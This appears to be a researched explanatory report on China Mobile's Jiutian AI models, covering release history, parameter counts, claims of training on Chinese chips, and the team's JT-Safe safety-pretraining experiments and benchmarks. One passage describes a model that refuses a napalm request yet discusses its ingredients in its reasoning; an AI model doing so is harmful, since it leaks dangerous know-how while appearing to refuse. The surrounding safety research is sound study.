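# China Mobile's Jiutian Large Models: Releases and Technical Claims

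## China Mobile and the Jiutian models it has announced since 2023

Jiutian (九天, "nine heavens") is a family of artificial intelligence models from China Mobile, the world's largest mobile operator by number of subscribers. The name also refers to the research unit that makes them. Since 2023 the company has announced a general-purpose model for other large Chinese firms to build on, successors that handle speech, images and video, dozens of models for particular industries, and a few small downloadable models with the prefix JT.

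China Mobile is a central state-owned enterprise. The national government controls it through its parent, the China Mobile Group, which holds most of the listed company, China Mobile Limited. Holders of shares traded in mainland China had 4.16 percent of the company in June 2026, according to its half-year report, *2026 年半年度报告* (2026). Operating revenue for the first half of 2026 was 538 billion yuan, according to China Mobile's *2026 Interim Results* (2026).

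China Mobile is state-owned, and most of the Jiutian users and partners it has named are also state firms or public bodies. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which oversees central state firms, sent its secretary general to the first big Jiutian launch.

By mid-2025, the Jiutian team had spent twelve years applying AI in telecommunications and information technology, according to China Daily's *Innovation platform for smart tech launched* (2025), and it had developed its foundation model in 2023. In July 2025, China Mobile inaugurated a separate company for this work, China Mobile Jiutian Artificial Intelligence Technology.

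### Terms used in the announcements

A foundation model, or base model, is a large model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to narrower tasks. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. Developers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, which ranges from a few billion for a small language model to a trillion or more for the largest. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers measure training data in tokens.

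Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Post-training then tunes it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Developers usually make an industry model by training a finished base model further on specialist material, such as tax rules or a phone network's fault logs.

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has a router that sends each token to only some of the model's parts, called experts. The parameters used for a single token are called active parameters. *JIUTIAN-139MoE*, a technical introduction to one of China Mobile's models, reports 13 billion active parameters in a design with two large experts and six small ones. The total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs, while the active count largely determines how much computation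 each token requires. If an announcement gives only one number and doesn't say which count it is, a buyer can't estimate both memory and computation from it.

A model has open weights if its developer has published its parameters, so others can download it and run it themselves. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks for scoring and comparing models.

### Zhongqing and its backers

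The first Jiutian large models were specialised. China Mobile's *Annual Report 2023* lists the release of Jiutian models for public administration and customer service among the events of that year up to August. The base model followed on October 12, 2023, at the main forum of China Mobile's annual partner conference. The model's full name, Jiutian-Zhongqing (九天·众擎), comes from an idiom about many hands making a load easy to lift, which fits China Mobile's aim of having other large companies use it as a shared starting point.

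The fullest account of the launch is a report by Sina (2023), which circulates in an English machine translation. The translation calls the model both "Nine days Mass Rocks pedestal large Model" and "Jiutian public base large model"; both names refer to Zhongqing. SASAC's secretary general Zhuang Shuxin, China Mobile's then chairman Yang Jie, Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and other China Mobile executives released the model together on stage, which is presumably why the annual report describes a joint release.

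China Mobile offered partner companies the base model, the computing power to adapt it, and platforms for training and running the result, so that each partner could have a model for its own line of business. To make this easier, China Mobile said, the training data already included specialist knowledge from eight industries, including telecommunications, energy, steel, construction and transport. It planned to begin with leading firms in each industry and open the platform to everyone later. At the same conference, it upgraded the two existing industry models and added three more, including one for running networks.

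Sina names six backers. The two best known, the shipping group COSCO and China Railway Construction Corporation, also appear in Global Times' *China Mobile unveils ‘Jiutian’ generative AI model, achieving self-reliance in key technologies* (2023). The other four, in the translation's wording, are CIIC Group, China Xinke, China Aviation Information and China Aviation Oil. Ma (2023), in *China Mobile unveiled large language model*, also reported support from several state-owned companies. Sina does not say whether "support" meant a signed contract, a trial, or only the use of a company's logo in a presentation.

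The annual report's entry for the launch names Zhongqing but does not give its size, and Sina, Global Times and Ma give no parameter count either. Applying JIUTIAN-139MoE's figure of 13 billion parameters to Zhongqing would be a guess, since a shared family name does not make them the same model.

The reports disagree by a factor of ten on the amount of training data. The translation of Sina's report gives more than 200 billion tokens, and Global Times gives over 2 trillion. The larger figure is probably right. Chinese groups large numbers by ten thousands and hundred millions, and translation software easily loses a zero when converting them. Two trillion was also an ordinary amount for a general model at the time. Meta had trained Llama 2, released that July, on about as much.

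China requires developers to register generative AI services before offering them to the general public. China Mobile says Jiutian completed registration in April 2024, six months after its launch, with one filing for the generative service and another for the underlying algorithm. According to the company, Jiutian was the first model from a central state-owned enterprise to obtain both. The filings show that Jiutian had official permission to serve the public, but they are not a measure of its quality. Many Chinese models were approved earlier; Global Times counted eleven by the end of August 2023, including Baidu's ERNIE Bot.

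### From Shanzhi to Jiutian 3.0

At the next partner conference, on October 12, 2024, China Mobile presented a second base model, Jiutian Shanzhi (九天善智). This multimodal model works with speech, images and video as well as text. The news site Huanqiu (环球网) described four functions of the model in *中国移动发布九天善智多模态基座大模型及30款自研行业大模型* (2024).

Shanzhi can take in more than 100,000 Chinese characters, extract the main points from several files at once and write an illustrated report on them. It also has full-duplex speech, meaning that it keeps listening while it talks, so a caller can interrupt it without disrupting the conversation. China Mobile said that this function could translate several dialects and recognise a caller's intention and mood, and intended it for customer service lines and personal assistants. Shanzhi can also produce pictures and video from a short prompt.

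The remaining function concerns structured data, the rows and columns of a database. China Mobile said the model could sort records into classes, forecast values and flag anomalies within minutes, even in a new field with few or no examples. A phone company has huge quantities of such data, including customer records and network measurements, and so do the power companies and banks that China Mobile hopes to sell to.

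According to the announcement, China Mobile trained Shanzhi entirely on Chinese hardware and software, and the model ranked high on several benchmarks. The announcement did not include a parameter count.

China Mobile released 30 industry models on the same day, spanning more than ten industries, including finance, transport, energy and manufacturing. The Shanghai Municipal Government's English notice, *China Mobile aims to revolutionize 5G and AI applications* (2024), describes the upgraded Jiutian model as "covering 30 industries and sectors", which appears to confuse the number of models with the number of industries. China Mobile named users for a few of the models. The government-services model powered a search platform in Heilongjiang province, and the medical model was running at Peking Union Medical College Hospital and at Guangzhou's emergency medical service. The company was also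 building an energy model called Kunlun with the oil company PetroChina. These examples are more informative than the 2023 list of backers because each names a product and a place where someone could ask about it.

On April 29, 2025, China Mobile announced three general models at the Digital China Summit in Fuzhou. The local newspaper 海峡都市报 covered them the next day in *“AI+”再升级！中国移动发布全栈AI科技矩阵 赋能数字未来* (2025). An upgraded multimodal model would interpret complex images, and a new structured-data model would analyse records. A "deep thinking" model, a type that works through intermediate steps before answering, would handle reasoning and decisions. China Mobile aimed all three at industry, energy, government and finance. The article doesn't give their sizes. Structured data, which had been one function of Shanzhi six months earlier, now had a separate model.

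At the partner conference of October 10 to 12, 2025, Yang Jie mentioned an AI model with a trillion parameters while reviewing what China Mobile and its partners had achieved together, as 环球网 (2025) reported. Yang did not name the model in that passage. It may have been a Jiutian model, but Yang credited it to joint work with partners, in a sentence that also covered computing clusters and datasets. The remark is too vague on its own to establish the size of any particular release.

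At the same conference, China Mobile announced plans to double its total investment in AI and bring Jiutian into the international top tier by the end of 2028, according to 环球网's *中国移动发布“AI+”行动计划升级暨“AI+”生态联盟* (2025). The second goal could be read as an admission that Jiutian is not yet in that tier.

In its 2025 results, China Mobile also said it had launched an upgraded foundation model, Jiutian 3.0. Linking it to one of the April models or to Yang's trillion parameters would be a guess.

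### 2026 and the turn to the platform

The next model with a stated size is Jiutian 35B, a language model with 35 billion parameters. Zhang Dong, a deputy general manager, spoke about it in July 2026 at a forum that China Mobile hosted during the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, though the company may well have released it some months earlier. The Star's *China Mobile unveils massive AI infrastructure push* (2026) classes it as a lightweight model and reports a high benchmark rank for it. By July, the company counted more than 50 industry models, up from 30 less than two years before.

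China Mobile launched MoMA, short for Mixture of Models and Agents, in July 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. MoMA is a service that gives customers access to many separate models and routes each request to a suitable one. Despite the similar name, it is not a mixture-of-experts model. By June 2026 it offered more than 300 models, according to 新华网 (Xinhua's website) in *中国移动亮相2026MWC上海展 好网络筑牢数智底座* (2026). These included Jiutian and the much better known DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. China Mobile said that routing, caching and compression cut the cost of each token by about 30 percent.

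A customer who signs up for MoMA may never send a request to a Jiutian model, so the platform's usage and revenue figures do not measure demand for China Mobile's own models.

The autumn events of 2026 went further in this direction. Chen Zhongyue, now China Mobile's chairman, gave the keynote on November 6 at the Mobile Network Conference in Guangzhou, where the partner conference had met the previous two autumns. *中国移动董事长陈忠岳：网络强基 智能共创* (李, 2026) covers the speech at length but does not mention Jiutian. Chen said that the company wanted to be the "switch" and "router" of intelligent services and promised that MoMA would carry all the mainstream models. On the same day, China Mobile opened MoMA further to outside firms and signed up thirteen partners. Other developers can put their models on the platform on the day of release, according to DoNews' *中国移动发布MoMA开放计划，共筑AI产业繁荣新生态* (2026). This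 does not mean that China Mobile has given up on Jiutian, but the company seems to have decided that it can earn money by carrying other developers' models, as it does by carrying other people's traffic.

Two weeks earlier, on October 24, the company had released a set of models for reconstructing and predicting events in physical space, such as traffic at a junction. *推动人工智能技术走出实验室，中国移动发布时空智能系列模型能力及标杆场景* (2026), which the business news site 第一财经 published and tagged as advertising, credits the models to China Mobile's industry research institute in Shanghai. These models are better left out of a count of Jiutian releases.

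### Which models outsiders can examine

Zhongqing, Shanzhi and the three models of April 2025 are the best-publicised Jiutian models, but they are the hardest to examine because they reached the public through press statements. The models China Mobile has opened are small and specialised. Opper, a company that sells access to many developers' models, says on its *China Mobile* page that several JT models with 8 billion parameters have open weights, inference code (the program needed to run them) and technical reports. It names the JT-Math, JT-Coder and JT-DA lines. Opper is a secondary source, but it has little reason to flatter these models because it offers none of them. The Jiutian team has also written papers on safety under the name JT-Safe.

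| Date | Occasion | Release | Stated size | Form of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By August 2023 | | Government and customer-service models | none given | annual report |
| October 12, 2023 | Partner conference | Zhongqing base model | none given | press statement, annual report |
| October 12, 2024 | Partner conference | Shanzhi multimodal model, 30 industry models | none given | press statement |
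| April 29, 2025 | Digital China Summit | Multimodal, structured-data and reasoning models | none given | press statement |
| During 2025 | | Jiutian 3.0 | none given | annual results |
| By July 2026 | World AI Conference | Jiutian 35B | 35 billion | press report of a speech |
| Undated | | JIUTIAN-139MoE | 13 billion active | technical introduction |
| Undated | | JT-Math, JT-Coder, JT-DA | 8 billion | open weights, code, technical reports |

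Outsiders can count the parameters of an open-weight model and run their own tests on it, which a press statement does not allow them to do. A press statement is good evidence that China Mobile offered a product under a particular name, on a particular date and for a particular purpose. An entry in the annual report strengthens that evidence, because a listed company is accountable to its shareholders for what it files. But outsiders have not necessarily checked the contents, and the Hong Kong exchange's notice on China Mobile's results says that the exchange takes no responsibility for their accuracy. Technical documents and tests are needed to establish how the company built Zhongqing or Shanzhi and how well either one works.

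## Model sizes, designs and the claim of training on Chinese chips

The most detailed technical documents on Jiutian cover two little-publicized language models, JIUTIAN-139MoE and JT-35B-Base. These documents are the best guide to how the Jiutian team builds a model and how much it discloses about the chips it uses.

### JIUTIAN-139MoE

The Jiutian team built this mixture-of-experts model from a dense one. Each layer of a language model normally has an attention part, which relates tokens to one another, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. The experts are alternative versions of the feed-forward network. The team first trained a dense model and copied its feed-forward network into one of two large "twin" experts. It made the other experts from randomly chosen parts of the same network. The experts therefore started with much of what the dense model had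 learned, and the team did not have to repeat that training.

JIUTIAN-139MoE has 38.8 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, in 40 layers, according to the model card of the same name. The card's sample code uses two bytes per parameter, so the weights fill about 78 gigabytes of memory. A dense model that uses the same amount of computation per token would need about a third of that memory. The team trained the model on 5 trillion tokens and offered it for download on China Mobile's site.

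The card's text describes eight experts, two large and six small, but its table of dimensions lists seven. The card also mentions a "special expert activation strategy" without specifying how the router picks experts.

If the feed-forward networks have the same form as those in Meta's LLaMA, which the team names as its starting point, the published dimensions give 8.5 billion parameters for one full-width network in every layer and 4.9 billion for the rest of the model. The total of 38.8 billion is then enough for about four full-width networks per layer. One full-width expert and six half-width ones would add up to four and match the table's count of seven. The card calls the twins "virtual", so they may be two router choices that share one set of weights. Two full-width experts and six at a third of the width would also add up to four. Either way, one full-width network per token would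 give about 13 billion active parameters, the published figure, so the router probably sends each token to one large expert or to a few small ones of the same combined width.

The team compared the chat version of JIUTIAN-139MoE with three open models of 13 or 14 billion parameters and with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The open models need a similar amount of computation but far less memory. On the team's own test, which had 200 multiple-choice questions for each of ten industries, JIUTIAN-139MoE came first in seven. Alibaba's Qwen-14B-Chat beat it in electric power, steel and telecommunications. In telecommunications, China Mobile's own industry, Qwen scored 71.5 percent to JIUTIAN's 67.0. JIUTIAN-139MoE won in finance and energy by one percentage point, or two questions.

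### JT-35B-Base

JT-35B-Base is a dense model. *JT-SAFE* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2025) lists 62 layers, a hidden size of 6,144 (how many numbers represent each token inside the model) and 35.4 billion parameters. Readers can check that total from the widths of the layers. The attention part has 48 query heads, each 128 numbers wide, but only 8 heads for keys and values, which reduces the memory the model needs while generating text. The feed-forward network has three weight matrices, each 6,144 by 24,576. Embedding tables turn tokens into numbers at the input and numbers back into tokens at the output.

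| Part of the model | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, one layer | 2 × 6,144 × 6,144 + 2 × 6,144 × 1,024 | 88 million |
| Feed-forward network, one layer | 3 × 6,144 × 24,576 | 453 million |
| All layers | 62 × 541 million | 33.5 billion |
| Separate input and output embeddings | 2 × 167,544 × 6,144 | 2.1 billion |
| Total | | 35.6 billion |

The sum is 0.2 billion above the stated size, possibly because the team counted the parameters before it enlarged the vocabulary. The team added 15,901 tokens to Qwen's original list of 151,643, and the same calculation with the original list gives 35.4 billion. The discrepancy is harmless, and the close match is a good sign that the published dimensions describe a real model.

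Feng and colleagues trained the model on 6.2 trillion tokens. By their own account, leading models at the time used 15 to 40 trillion. Pre-training had three stages:

- 4.5 trillion tokens of general text, in sequences of 4,096 tokens.
- 1.5 trillion tokens with more code, mathematics and science, including documents that the team had labelled with their date, source and safety rating.
- 0.2 trillion tokens in sequences of up to 32,768, to teach the model to handle long documents.

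Attention takes much more computation as sequences grow, so the team left long sequences until the end of training. At several points, it also merged saved copies of the model by averaging their parameters, then started the next stage from whichever version tested best.

### Other models called 35B

These figures describe a model from 2025, and China Mobile has since used the label "35B" for others. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) presented JT-Safe-V2-35B in *JT-SAFE-V2* and released its weights. They had changed the pre-training method. Developers usually lower the learning rate, the size of each correction to the parameters, as training nears its end. The team instead kept the rate high, saved copies of the model at regular intervals, averaged them afterwards in several ways and chose the average that did best on validation tests. The paper gives neither a table of layers nor a token total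 for the new model, so the 62 layers and 6.2 trillion tokens of 2025 may not apply to it.

Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models, lists another model in *JT-35B-Flash*. It says China Mobile released the model, also called JT-35B-Flash, on May 14, 2026, with 35 billion parameters and an input limit of 256,000 tokens, eight times the limit in the 2025 report. JT-35B-Flash's weights are private and JT-Safe-V2-35B's are public, so the two are separate releases, though they could share a base model.

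The model that the press calls "Jiutian 35B" is harder to identify. GMT8 Press' *Wallen Technology is the first to complete the pre-adaptation* (2026) reports that a Chinese chip maker announced on April 26, 2026, that China Mobile was about to release it. That timing fits JT-35B-Flash, which came out less than three weeks later, but not a model that the team had described the previous October. The lightweight 35B model that The Star reported on in July is probably the same one, but these accounts don't confirm it.

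### Smaller and larger models

The open JT-Math, JT-Coder and JT-DA models each have 8 billion parameters and take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, small enough to fit on one good graphics card. JiuTian's *JT-Math-8B-Instruct* (2025), a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, offers the mathematics model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and its files date from July 2025. China Mobile also has a use for such models in MoMA, its routing service. Feng and colleagues included JT-Math-8B and a coding model of the same size as cheap options when they tested the router.

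JT-4.1 Flash 236B A21B is at the other end, with 236 billion parameters. The July 2026 version accepts both images and text, according to Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do JT-4.1 Flash 236B A21B (Reasoning)*. By the usual naming convention, "A21B" means 21 billion active parameters, which would make this a mixture-of-experts model. Its weights are private, so outsiders can't check either number.

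A case study by the supplier 神州鲲泰 (Shenzhou Kuntai), a server brand of the IT company Digital China, lists more sizes of Jiutian's language model: 9 billion, 13.9 billion and 57 billion parameters, and one in the hundred-billion class. The "139" in JIUTIAN-139MoE may come from the 13.9 billion figure, although 139 is also a well-known China Mobile phone prefix. The case study describes Zhongqing, the shared base model of 2023, as built on this language model but does not specify which size.

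### What "Chinese chips" can mean

American export controls restrict the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, so a state-owned company has good reason to advertise that it can do without them. The main domestic alternative is Huawei's Ascend line of neural processing units (NPUs), chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. A model can be connected with Chinese chips in different ways. Its developers may have designed it to be compatible with them or trained it partly or wholly on them, or an engineer may have run the finished model on them. Training is much harder than running a finished model, since it can require thousands of chips to work in sync for weeks, while a model of 35 billion parameters can answer questions on a handful.

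Feng and colleagues write that they designed JT-35B-Base to be compatible with Huawei's Ascend 910B, but they don't explain which features serve that purpose. The components they list are also standard in models trained on Nvidia chips. In their account of pre-training, they describe software that saves the model every five minutes and recovers from failed machines without human help, but they don't name any chip. The compatibility claim doesn't show that the model was trained on Ascend chips, because a team that trained entirely on Nvidia hardware could also have designed for compatibility, for instance if its customers owned Ascend servers.

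JIUTIAN-139MoE comes a little closer to supporting the claim of training partly on Chinese chips. The team ran it on a computing platform with both GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia is known for, and NPUs. The team says it can train on either and move a run between two different kinds of cluster without loss. The model card lists 896 "GPU cards" for this model but doesn't name the manufacturer. Nvidia is the most likely, but Chinese companies make GPUs too.

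The claim to have moved a run "without loss" is substantial, because chips from different makers round numbers differently and their software may carry out the same operation in slightly different ways. A model that was learning steadily on one cluster can therefore stop learning properly on the other. China Telecom, another state-owned operator, faced this problem with its TeleChat models. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes starting with a tiny model on a single chip, comparing its error on both platforms, then adding chips and parameters until a difference appears. In one large project, the model's predictions matched on the two platforms at first but differed once it began to learn. The cause was the software's inconsistent handling of weight decay, a routine step that shrinks the parameters slightly. The Jiutian card has no comparison of this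 kind, so readers cannot judge how well the switch worked.

The best evidence that Jiutian was trained at least partly on Ascend chips is a case study by 神州鲲泰, which supplied more than 400 servers based on Huawei's Kunpeng and Ascend processors for uses including the daily training of Jiutian's language model. If each server held eight Ascend chips, that would be at least 3,200 chips. The supplier should know what it delivered, but the case study is also advertising, and parts of it are predictions, such as that the servers "will become" the model's core computing base. It doesn't specify which version was trained on the servers or how much of the training they handled.

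China Mobile has access to more Chinese hardware than that. In 2026 the industry ministry selected the company's all-domestic training cluster, which has more than 10,000 AI chips, as a model case of AI use, according to 千龙网's *双案例入选！移动云以算力+安全筑牢AI产业底座* (2026). The cluster belongs to the company's cloud business, which also serves outside customers, so its existence doesn't establish where Jiutian was trained.

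China Mobile said in October 2024 that Shanzhi was trained wholly on Chinese chips, and 神州鲲泰 also lists "full-stack" domestic technology among the features of the Jiutian language model. Neither account gives details that would allow the claim to be checked, such as the chip model, the number of chips or the length of the training run.

According to Global Times, China Mobile claimed in 2023 that it had developed the model's structure and configuration independently and achieved self-reliance in core technologies, including data building and pre-training. Its report names no chips. A team can write all its own training code and still run it on Nvidia hardware, so this claim belongs under none of the four headings.

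**Run on Chinese chips after training.** The evidence for this is more specific. GMT8 Press reported that the chip maker in the April 2026 announcement had adapted the 35B model to its 166 series and checked that the model ran stably with low memory use. Machine translation gives the company's name as both "Wallen" and "Birch", but it is probably Biren Technology, a GPU company in Shanghai. Two days later another Chinese GPU maker, Moore Threads, announced the same kind of test on its S5000. GMT8 Press' *Moore Threads S5000 completes the adaptation of China Mobile's Day 35B* (2026) presents this as the first time a domestic GPU had supported the large-scale use of a central state firm's model, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier announcement. Both tests concern inference, the running of a finished model, and are not evidence of how China Mobile trained it.

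Adaptations like these are also common. 云鹏 (2026) observes in *国芯训国模，真交卷了* that many Chinese teams have adapted models to domestic chips for inference, but very few have completed pre-training of a model with more than 100 billion parameters on those chips.

### The comparison with China Telecom

China Telecom is one of those few, and its reports are a useful comparison because the two companies are so similar. Its engineers trained an early version of TeleChat on 640 Nvidia A100 chips and later moved to a cluster of about 8,000 Ascend chips, according to *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025). Liu and colleagues state that they trained the whole TeleChat3 series end to end on Ascend chips with Huawei's MindSpore software. The models range from 105 billion to 1,119 billion parameters, and the largest was trained on 8,192 chips.

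Huawei employees helped write the report, and Huawei would like to sell more Ascend chips, but the report gains much of its credibility from describing problems that a sales pitch would be unlikely to dwell on. For example, the chips had a power-saving mode that slowed them down when they received many very short tasks, as happens when a mixture-of-experts model sends tokens to its experts. The chips repeatedly entered this mode during training. After engineers changed the firmware setting, training on 4,096 chips ran 25 to 30 percent faster.

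In November 2026 China Telecom followed with Xing4.1-Preview, which has 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. The company trained the model from start to finish on 8,192 of the newer Ascend 910C chips and published the weights with a 32-page technical report, according to 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026).

A Chinese phone company can therefore train a very large model entirely on Ascend chips and document it. This makes China Mobile's claim about Shanzhi believable, but it also makes the thin documentation more noticeable. Still, silence about the chips is weak evidence either way, because a company may have commercial or political reasons not to name its suppliers, whether it bought from Huawei or Nvidia.

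### An estimate of the computing needed

A rough calculation can at least show whether training JT-35B-Base on Ascend chips was within reach. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and token: two to pass the token through the model and four to work out how to correct the parameters. For 35.4 billion parameters and 6.2 trillion tokens,

6 × (35.4 × 10⁹) × (6.2 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

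Converting this into time requires a chip's peak speed and its utilisation, the share of that speed achieved in a real training run. Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports 30.0 percent utilisation on about 6,000 Ascend chips. For the 910B, the estimate assumes a peak of 300 trillion operations per second, which is a round figure and not a published specification. Each chip would then do about 7.8 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a day, and the whole run would take roughly 170,000 chip-days. With an assumed peak of 250 trillion, the run would take about 200,000 chip-days, and with 400 trillion, about 127,000.

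The utilisation figure could be too high or too low. Chips spend more time exchanging data when training a mixture-of-experts model like Pangu Ultra MoE than when training a dense model, so JT-35B-Base might have run more efficiently. But Huawei's engineers know their own chips better than China Mobile's engineers do, so it might also have run less efficiently. The calculation also leaves out failed runs, preliminary experiments and post-training.

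If the job took 170,000 chip-days, 400 servers with eight chips each, or 3,200 chips in total, could have finished it in just under two months.

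## The company's own experiments on safety and general ability

The Jiutian team based its safety research on JT-35B-Base. The team's central idea is that language models give harmful and false answers mainly because of what they learn in pre-training, so developers should improve the training data rather than rely only on later corrections. Feng and colleagues made this argument in an October 2025 paper on JT-Safe-35B and developed it further in a May 2026 paper on JT-Safe-V2-35B. The team ran the tests in both papers itself.

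### Why the team blames the training data

In pre-training, a model learns the errors and biases in its training text along with the facts. Feng and colleagues argue that no amount of cleaning can remove every error from trillions of tokens. The model also receives each document as a string of tokens, with no information about who wrote it, when or why. If an old article and a new one name different presidents, for example, the model needs the dates to identify the current one.

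On false answers, the team relies on *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. The paper compares writing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a statement is true, and proves that a model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in judging. A model can't reliably judge facts that follow no learnable pattern, such as people's birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has only been pre-trained should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

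This supports the claim that false answers begin in pre-training, but not the team's remedy. The proof holds even if the training data contain no errors, and labeling documents with their date and source doesn't make a rarely mentioned birthday appear more often in the data. Kalai and colleagues recommend changing how benchmarks are scored, so that models no longer score better by guessing than by admitting they don't know. Labels may still help with other mistakes, such as outdated facts.

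Outside studies offer better evidence for treating harmful answers in pre-training. For *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues rewrote harmful web pages to explain the dangers, added examples of refusals and tagged unsafe passages. The success rate of attacks on their 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 38.8 percent to 8.4 percent. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) found that safety behaviour learned only in post-training faded quickly with further training, while behaviour learned in both pre-training and post-training lasted better.

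### How Data with World Context works

The team calls its method Data with World Context (DWC). In the first version, Feng and colleagues attached these labels to documents:

- time, place and author
- subject, in two levels, such as "Physics/Dynamics"
- source, with a rating of its popularity and authority
- type of dialogue, such as casual chat or customer service
- intended audience, sentiment and difficulty
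- safety risk, judged from both the text and its source

The labels entered training in the second stage of pre-training, after 4.5 trillion of the 6.2 trillion tokens.

For the second version, Feng and colleagues organised the labels into three layers. The factual layer covers names, dates, places and sources. The logical layer marks how statements relate, for instance as cause and effect or as steps in an argument. The cognitive layer describes a document's purpose, audience and "value perspectives". The team also broke some long documents into lists of knowledge points.

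In this version the labels come before the text, between special tokens that mark where they begin and end. The model reads them but doesn't have to predict them. If M stands for the labels and x₁, x₂, … for the tokens of the document, the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, is

loss = −Σ log P(xₜ | M, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the document's tokens only.

Other teams had already used this technique. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each page's web domain before its text and left the domain out of the loss. Their model needed 33 percent less data to match an ordinary model's average score. But models trained only on labelled text did worse on unlabelled text, so the researchers removed the labels for the last 10 percent of training.

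The Jiutian team had a similar problem. Feng and colleagues report that when users asked short questions without labels, the model often failed to draw on its background knowledge. They add a standard prefix to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The prefix might be an instruction to deliberate and put safety first. In post-training, the model is trained on high-quality answers that follow such prefixes, and in use it receives a default prefix with each request.

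Post-training of the first JT-Safe used the labels more directly. In reinforcement learning, where a model tries out answers and learns from their scores, one score depended on whether the training data supported the answer and whether that support came from a reliable source. Two other scores measured safety and correctness.

Other research suggests that the kind of label matters. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds in models with 1.5 billion parameters. Full web addresses and fine-grained quality scores, placed before the text, let a model reach the usual result with 40 percent fewer tokens. Coarse quality scores and broad subject labels had no noticeable effect, and combining two useful labels added nothing by the end of training. The Jiutian team tested its labels only together, so its results can't show which ones helped.

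### What the team means by safety

For post-training, Feng and colleagues compiled more than 100,000 safety examples in six areas: politically sensitive content, bias and discrimination, prohibited content, abusive language, pornography and misinformation. They added rules for more than ten fields of work, including "Party Building and Government Affairs". They also say their safety filter removes political, pornographic and illegal material from pre-training text. A high safety score may therefore partly reflect compliance with Chinese content rules, which a foreign buyer might not regard as safety.

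The team also trained the model to reason safely. In one of the team's examples, a model refuses to explain how to make napalm but discusses ingredients in its reasoning. To prevent this, the team had a safer model answer dangerous prompts several times and kept only the prompts for which every answer was safe. The resulting examples are safe, but this method also discards the prompts most likely to draw unsafe answers.

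### The effect of the labels in JT-Safe

The team ran an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one ingredient of a model to find out what it contributed. They ran the second stage of pre-training with and without DWC, then tested both base models and their post-trained versions. Higher scores are better.

| Benchmark | Base, no DWC | Base, DWC | Post-trained, no DWC | Post-trained, DWC |
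|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flames (safety) | 80.70 | 84.35 | 97.98 | 99.38 |
| XSTest (safety) | 84.19 | 86.59 | 93.33 | 94.76 |
| Forbidden (safety) | 82.74 | 87.03 | 99.13 | 99.44 |
| StrongReject (safety) | 84.26 | 84.20 | 92.05 | 95.71 |
| Average of the four safety tests | 82.97 | 85.54 | 95.62 | 97.32 |
| ChineseSimpleQA (factual questions) | 29.10 | 29.70 | 59.30 | 69.80 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 77.37 | 80.07 | 79.53 | 80.46 |
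| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 54.07 | 49.76 | 60.14 | 65.12 |
| AIME-2024 (competition mathematics) | 20.00 | 20.00 | 23.33 | 36.67 |

DWC raised the base model's average safety score by 2.6 points. Scores rose on three of the four tests and stayed flat on StrongReject. On knowledge tests, DWC raised the MMLU score by 2.7 points but lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 4.3. Feng and colleagues highlight the MMLU gain but don't explain the MMLU-Pro loss.

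Post-training made a much larger difference, raising the safety average by 12.7 points without any DWC. This counts against the argument that safety depends mainly on pre-training data. However, these tests may miss the main benefit of early safety training, which in other studies appeared when researchers attacked a model or trained it further. DWC's largest safety gain after post-training was 3.7 points on StrongReject, which the team describes as a challenging adversarial test.

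The labels barely changed the base model's score on ChineseSimpleQA, yet the post-trained models differ by 10.5 points. The team attributes this gap to its reinforcement learning, which it says draws on the DWC data. But it doesn't state that both models had the same post-training, and it describes JT-Safe-35B as the model that combines all its improvements, so the gap could come partly from better post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studies a different question but offers a cleaner comparison, because its four models had identical post-training and differences from their pre-training data persisted.

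Chance may also account for some of the gains. AIME-2024 has 30 problems, so the rise from 23.33 to 36.67 percent means four more correct answers. The team also reports a lower training loss with DWC, but this is weak evidence of a better model, because Fan and colleagues found that a label can lower the loss simply by containing words the model can copy.

### The comparison with rival models

The first paper's headline result is an average gain of 1.79 percent in safety and trustworthiness over a Qwen model "of a similar scale", Qwen3-30B-A3B. The figure is really in percentage points. JT-Safe-35B leads by 97.32 to 95.62 in safety and by 69.80 to 67.92 in trustworthiness, which rests on ChineseSimpleQA alone:

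(1.70 + 1.88) / 2 = 1.79.

The two models are similar in total size, but the Qwen model is a mixture of experts that activates only 3 billion parameters per token. JT-Safe-35B uses all of its 35.4 billion, so it needs about twelve times as much computation for each token.

The team also stresses how few training tokens it used, but this did not necessarily save computation. A model with 3 billion active parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens, the most that the team attributes to leading models, would need only about 7 × 10²³ operations, roughly half the estimate for JT-35B-Base.

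| Model | General | Industry | Safety | Trustworthiness | Average | Average without Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 72.85 | 40.60 | 97.63 | 81.08 | 73.04 | 83.85 |
| JT-Safe-35B | 71.68 | 51.95 | 97.32 | 69.80 | 72.69 | 79.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 77.93 | 33.50 | 93.98 | 67.32 | 68.18 | 79.74 |
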